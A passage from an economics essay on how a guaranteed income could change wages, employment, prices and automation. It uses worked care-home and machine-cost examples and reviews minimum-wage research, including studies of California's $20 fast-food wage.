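The formula assumes that each firm has to pay the going wage. Zipperer explains that in such a market, an employer who cut pay by one cent would lose all her staff at once. Real workers stay for somewhat less than they could get elsewhere because they have childcare to arrange, a bus route they rely on and shifts that suit them. Employers can therefore pay people less than their work is worth, a situation economists call monopsony.

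Suppose each carer's work at a care home brings in $20 an hour. Ten carers will work there for $15, and the home has to offer another 50 cents to attract each additional one. The eleventh carer would cost $15.50, plus a 50-cent raise for each of the ten already there, because the home can't easily pay a newcomer more than the others. That comes to $20.50, which is more than the carer would bring in, so the manager stops at ten and puts up with a vacancy. The home's surplus is 10 × $5 = $50 an hour.

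If the government sets a minimum wage of $17, 14 people want to work at that wage. Each costs $17 and brings in $20, so the manager hires all 14. Pay and employment both rise, and her surplus falls to $42. If the minimum were above $20, she would hire no one.

A guaranteed income would have a different effect from this minimum wage because it changes how many people want the job. If every carer wanted $2 more, the manager would have to pay $17 to keep all ten. Her best choice would be to pay $16 and keep eight. The carers who stayed would get half of the extra $2, and employment would fall.

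| | Pay per hour | Carers | Home's surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $15.00 | 10 | $50.00 |
| Minimum wage of $17 | $17.00 | 14 | $42.00 |
| Guarantee: everyone wants $2 more | $16.00 | 8 | $32.00 |
| Guarantee: ten want $1 more, and people switch jobs more readily | $16.75 | 13 | $42.25 |

The last row adds another effect. People with money in the bank can afford a few weeks without pay, so they may move to a better employer for a smaller difference in pay. If each additional carer needs only 25 cents more instead of 50, the home gains more by raising pay, and it does best with 13 carers at $16.75. So a guarantee could raise both pay and employment at a firm that had been underpaying, if it made workers sufficiently more willing to change jobs for better pay. But the three new carers must come from other employers or from people who had no job, so the homes can't all grow at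 once if the guarantee has shrunk the workforce.

The German trial gives little support for this more hopeful case because recipients applied for fewer jobs than the control group. However, no employer in the trial was competing for them with better offers.

### Evidence from minimum wages

No country has had a lasting guaranteed income large enough to show how employers respond. Minimum wage increases are the best-studied substitute. A firm whose wage bill rises by 7 per cent has the same options for covering the cost whether a law or a shortage of staff caused the rise, so the minimum wage findings on prices, profits and machines should carry over fairly well. The findings on employment carry over less well, because a minimum wage attracts applicants while a guaranteed income reduces their number. Also, people who lose jobs because of a minimum wage usually wanted to keep them, while people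 who quit because of a guaranteed income chose to leave.

Economists compare job losses with the gain in pay using a ratio called the own-wage elasticity. If a minimum wage raises pay by 10 per cent and employment falls by 1 per cent, the elasticity is −0.1. Zipperer cites a review of 55 studies with a median of −0.17. At that median, a 10 per cent pay rise reduces jobs by 1.7 per cent and increases the total paid to low-wage workers by about 8 per cent. The median was −0.04 for studies of all low-wage workers, rather than only teenagers or restaurant staff. The total paid to these workers falls only if the elasticity is more negative than −1.

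In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) dispute the reassuring results. They re-examined an influential study by Dube, Lindner and others of 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016. That study compared each state with states that had not changed their minimum, and found that the number of jobs lost below the new minimum almost exactly matched the number gained just above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object to two of the study's choices in particular.

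The study measured jobs as a share of the population, which can hide job losses. If a state has 1,000 jobs and 2,000 people, and a higher minimum wage eliminates ten jobs while 20 people move away, the share is still 50 per cent. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population constant, they found significant job losses. The study also counted only jobs paying from $4 below to $5 above the new minimum. If a restaurant closes, that count misses the job of its well-paid manager. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found losses outside that range as well.

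City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), from the conservative Manhattan Institute, puts the average loss in the estimates it discusses at about 1 per cent of jobs, and somewhat more in restaurants, where the job losses probably outweigh the gain in pay. Its writer is cautious about the result, because the population decline might have begun before the minimum wages rose, or people might have been leaving because of housing costs. One of the studies that Dube and Lindner reviewed found low-skilled workers moving towards states with higher minimum wages, which would be surprising if those states were driving them out. The results also change when California and New York get less weight. The dispute is about whether typical past increases eliminated few jobs or almost none overall, and the disagreement is sharper about restaurants.

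### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in one step. The new minimum is about 77 per cent of the state's median hourly wage, which is very high by American standards. The increase is a demanding test of whether employers can absorb higher pay, because independent restaurants could still pay $16 and draw customers away from the chains. Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage* makes this point in its summary of the main study that found little harm.

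*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube 2026) uses payroll records up to the autumn of 2025. Average fast-food pay rose by about 7 per cent compared with other states. This was much less than the 25 per cent increase in the minimum wage because many workers already earned more than $16, some worked for restaurants that the law left out, and some may have lost hours. A simple comparison with other states gave about 1.3 per cent fewer jobs (an elasticity of −0.19). When Dube gave more weight to states whose fast-food employment had moved like California's before the law, the estimate shrank to 0.3 per cent fewer jobs (an elasticity of −0.04). Across 32 versions of the analysis, the results ranged from about 2 per cent fewer jobs to about 1.8 per cent more.

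Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) used the same two sources of data in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* and found larger losses. In a version revised after Dube's paper appeared, they put the fall in employment at 1.5 to 3 per cent after one year and about 3.5 per cent after two. Even with a 3.5 per cent fall, a 7 per cent rise in average pay would leave fast-food workers as a group earning about 3 per cent more in total, though the people who would have held the missing jobs would be worse off. The group's gain could disappear if job losses keep growing, as one would expect if restaurants replace their equipment only when it wears out.

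Both studies can be partly right about what happened inside the restaurants. Dube found that the number of workers leaving their jobs fell by 1.7 to 4.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, so a 7 per cent rise would mean 12 to 29 per cent fewer leavers. In the café, where 20 people left each year and replacing each one cost $1,500, that would save between $3,600 and $8,800 a year, or 17 to 42 per cent of the cost of the rise. Dube thinks lower turnover also helps explain why one of the data sources shows larger job losses than the other. Such large effects on quitting are a sign that these employers had some power over wages. But the effects are several times larger than those found in earlier restaurant studies, so they may not apply elsewhere.

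Researchers disagree about hours too. The Shift Project's *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage* (2024) surveyed 3,420 fast-food workers in California and compared them with 6,194 retail workers there and 14,416 fast-food and retail workers in other western states. Pay rose a lot, and the researchers found no effect on hours, scheduling or benefits. Pandit, a researcher at Northeastern University, found in a draft paper that restaurants did cut hours and shifts, without large immediate job losses. Owners and managers of more than 100 restaurants in Santa Cruz and the Central Valley told a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, about shorter hours, less overtime, higher prices and faster automation, according to The Washington Times (2026). Owners know their own businesses, but many had reason to dislike the law, and their accounts can't separate its effect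 from that of higher ingredient prices or weaker sales.

Customers paid for much of the wage increase through higher prices. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, compared four Californian metropolitan areas with 17 elsewhere, and found that by December 2024 the price of eating out had risen 3.3 to 3.6 per cent more than in the other areas. Grocery prices showed no such difference. If pay is 30 per cent of a restaurant's costs, a 7 per cent pay rise would explain a price rise of only 2.1 per cent, and the price index also covers full-service restaurants, which the law did not apply to. Clemens and colleagues think some of those restaurants raised their prices too, and that fast-food chains changed how they prepare food and the quality of what they sell. *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a post on the economics blog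 Marginal Revolution, describes the price rise and the job losses as consistent. If customers buy 1 per cent less for each 1 per cent increase in price, a 3.4 per cent price rise would cut sales by about the same percentage as the fall in jobs that Clemens and colleagues found.

For a household that spends 6 per cent of its budget on eating out, the increase adds 0.2 per cent to the cost of living, or $24 a year for someone who lives on $12,000. A guaranteed income would raise pay in many industries at once, so customers would have fewer cheaper alternatives. Each firm could then raise its prices more easily, which would probably protect jobs at customers' expense.

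### Low pay after the pandemic

The worker shortage after the pandemic is closer to claim 5, because employers raised pay to fill jobs and not only because a law required it. Dube and Lindner note that American wage inequality fell in these years, while state minimum wages were also rising, so it is hard to say how much of the pay increase came from the shortage.

In *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023) studied fast-food restaurants during a seven-year series of increases that raised some minimum wages to $15. They compared each county with a weighted average of other counties that had followed the same path before the increases. Pay rose substantially without job losses, even in counties where wages had been low. At McDonald's, wages rose faster than prices and fewer workers left. They interpret this as evidence that employers had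 been underpaying workers and had to give up some of what they gained by doing so. In the tight labor market after the pandemic, higher minimum wages increased employment. They attribute this to workers having become more willing to change jobs for better pay, as in the last row of the care home table.

A guaranteed income might have the same effect on people's readiness to move, but much else was different in those years. Customers were coming back to restaurants with savings to spend, so employers wanted more staff just when staff were scarce. Under a guarantee paid for by taxes, many customers would have less to spend. Illness and closed schools had also kept people away from work, but these causes faded within a few years, whereas a guarantee would last.

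Consumer prices are an even poorer guide to the effects of raising pay. They rose by about 8 per cent in the United States in 2022, but higher pay at low-wage employers probably accounts for little of that. If those employers had raised pay by 15 per cent, and labour was 30 per cent of their costs and their products 20 per cent of household spending, passing on the full cost would have raised living costs by only 0.9 per cent. Energy prices, supply problems and government spending could have contributed much more.

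### When higher pay brings in machines

If a worker costs $15 an hour and a machine that does the same job costs $16, the employer keeps the worker. If a guaranteed income leads her to ask for $15.75, he pays it, because that is still 25 cents less than the machine. If she asks for $17, he buys the machine. The most she can gain is $1 an hour, or 6.7 per cent, because he won't pay her more than the machine costs. A 7 per cent rise, like the one in the café, would take her pay to $16.05, which is 5 cents more than the machine.

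The machine also limits price increases, because the cost of this work never goes above $16, however many workers leave. If the work makes up 30 per cent of the firm's costs, customers pay at most about 2 per cent more. A worker who quits because she prefers the guaranteed income to a $16 job loses nothing when a machine replaces her.

When a worker wants higher pay to stay, her colleagues may lose out, because machines often replace a whole team. Suppose a machine does the work of ten people for $160 an hour, and the firm needs all ten jobs done. Eight of its workers would stay for $16 an hour, but the other two want $17. If the firm has to pay everyone the same, keeping all ten costs $170 an hour, so it buys the machine. The eight lose jobs they would have kept at a wage the firm could afford.

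Pay rises also affect when firms automate, since machines get cheaper. If a machine costs $16 an hour now and its cost falls by 5 per cent a year, it will cost $15.20 next year and $14.44 the year after. A worker paid $15 an hour keeps her job until the second year. At $15.50 she keeps it until the first, and at just over $16 she loses it now. By raising her pay, the guarantee brings forward by up to two years a replacement that was coming anyway. If the machine's cost stayed at $16, the guarantee would be the whole cause of the replacement. A buyer also considers wages over the machine's whole life, perhaps ten years, so a permanent guarantee would give firms more reason to invest than a three-year trial with the same payments. A tax of $1 an hour on the machine, like the tax on automated jobs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour, would let the worker's pay rise to $17 before the machine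 became cheaper.

The best American evidence that employers automate when wages rise is *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the payroll study of young workers, and four colleagues. The paper links records of imported industrial robots to census data on individual factories from 1992 to 2021, and compares similar firms on either side of state borders where the minimum wage differed. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage made factories about 8 per cent more likely to adopt robots. If 10 in every 1,000 factories would otherwise have adopted them, about 11 would at the higher wage. Fortune (2026) describes this finding and the payroll study together as a squeeze on workers from both ends, with AI taking entry-level office jobs and robots taking factory jobs.

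Because the practice is uncommon, an 8 per cent increase amounts to a small number of factories. But most factory workers earn more than the minimum wage, so a 10 per cent rise in the minimum raises a typical factory's wage bill by much less than 10 per cent. A guarantee that raised the pay of everyone at the factory by 7 per cent could have a larger effect than the study's figure suggests.

Findings from China are similar. Freeman (2020) reports that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to import more robots between 2001 and 2012, especially large firms and those with a lot of routine work. Each robot replaced about 15 workers on average, yet firms that bought robots went on to employ more people and pay them better. This could happen if robots let firms sell more, although some of the extra sales may have come from rivals that then shrank. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*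 (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) compared neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders and found that minimum wages had almost no effect on robot adoption in 2004–2007. Dube and Lindner note that it did find an increase in other years. The response probably depends on how close a robot's cost already is to a worker's.

Two American studies that Dube and Lindner discuss found that higher minimum wages reduce the number of low-paid workers in routine jobs that machines could do. One found that low-wage employment fell as a result, and the other that the workers moved into other low-wage jobs that were growing. Dube and Lindner think the wider evidence favours the second finding. However, those workers were looking for jobs when machines could do much less than they can now.

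Raising low wages can even slow one kind of automation. Some software lets a firm replace a skilled employee with a lower-paid, less skilled one who follows the software's instructions. If the lower-paid employee's wage rises from $15 to $18 an hour, the firm saves less by using the software. Another study that Dube and Lindner cite found that higher minimum wages increased the number of routine jobs and reduced the number of mid-skilled IT jobs. The drop in IT jobs suggests that firms were installing less of this technology.

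### Jobs that machines cannot do

If only a person can wash and dress a care home resident, competition from machines does not limit carers' pay. If carers become scarce, their pay can keep rising for as long as someone will pay the fees. Suppose pay is 60 per cent of a care home's costs and rises by 3 per cent a year while its other costs stay the same. After ten years, carers earn 34 per cent more, and a fee of $6,000 a month has risen to about $7,240. The home can do little to offset the increase, because a carer who looks after more residents in the same time usually gives worse care.

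Care homes can raise pay only as far as residents, their families or the state will cover the higher fees. Some families would stop paying and look after their relatives themselves, which a guaranteed income would make easier. Where the state pays for care, the higher fees add to public spending on top of the guaranteed income, though the state recovers part of the increase through tax on carers' higher wages. Families also get better care if higher pay keeps experienced carers in the job, as the study of nursing homes suggests.

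As machines make other things cheaper, people are likely to spend a larger share of their budgets on work that still needs a person, so a pay rise would add more to their cost of living. Someone who spends half of a $12,000 UBI on services like care would pay $252 more if the workers' pay rose 7 per cent, five times the $50 calculated at the start. But if machines made everything else she buys 10 per cent cheaper, she would save $600.
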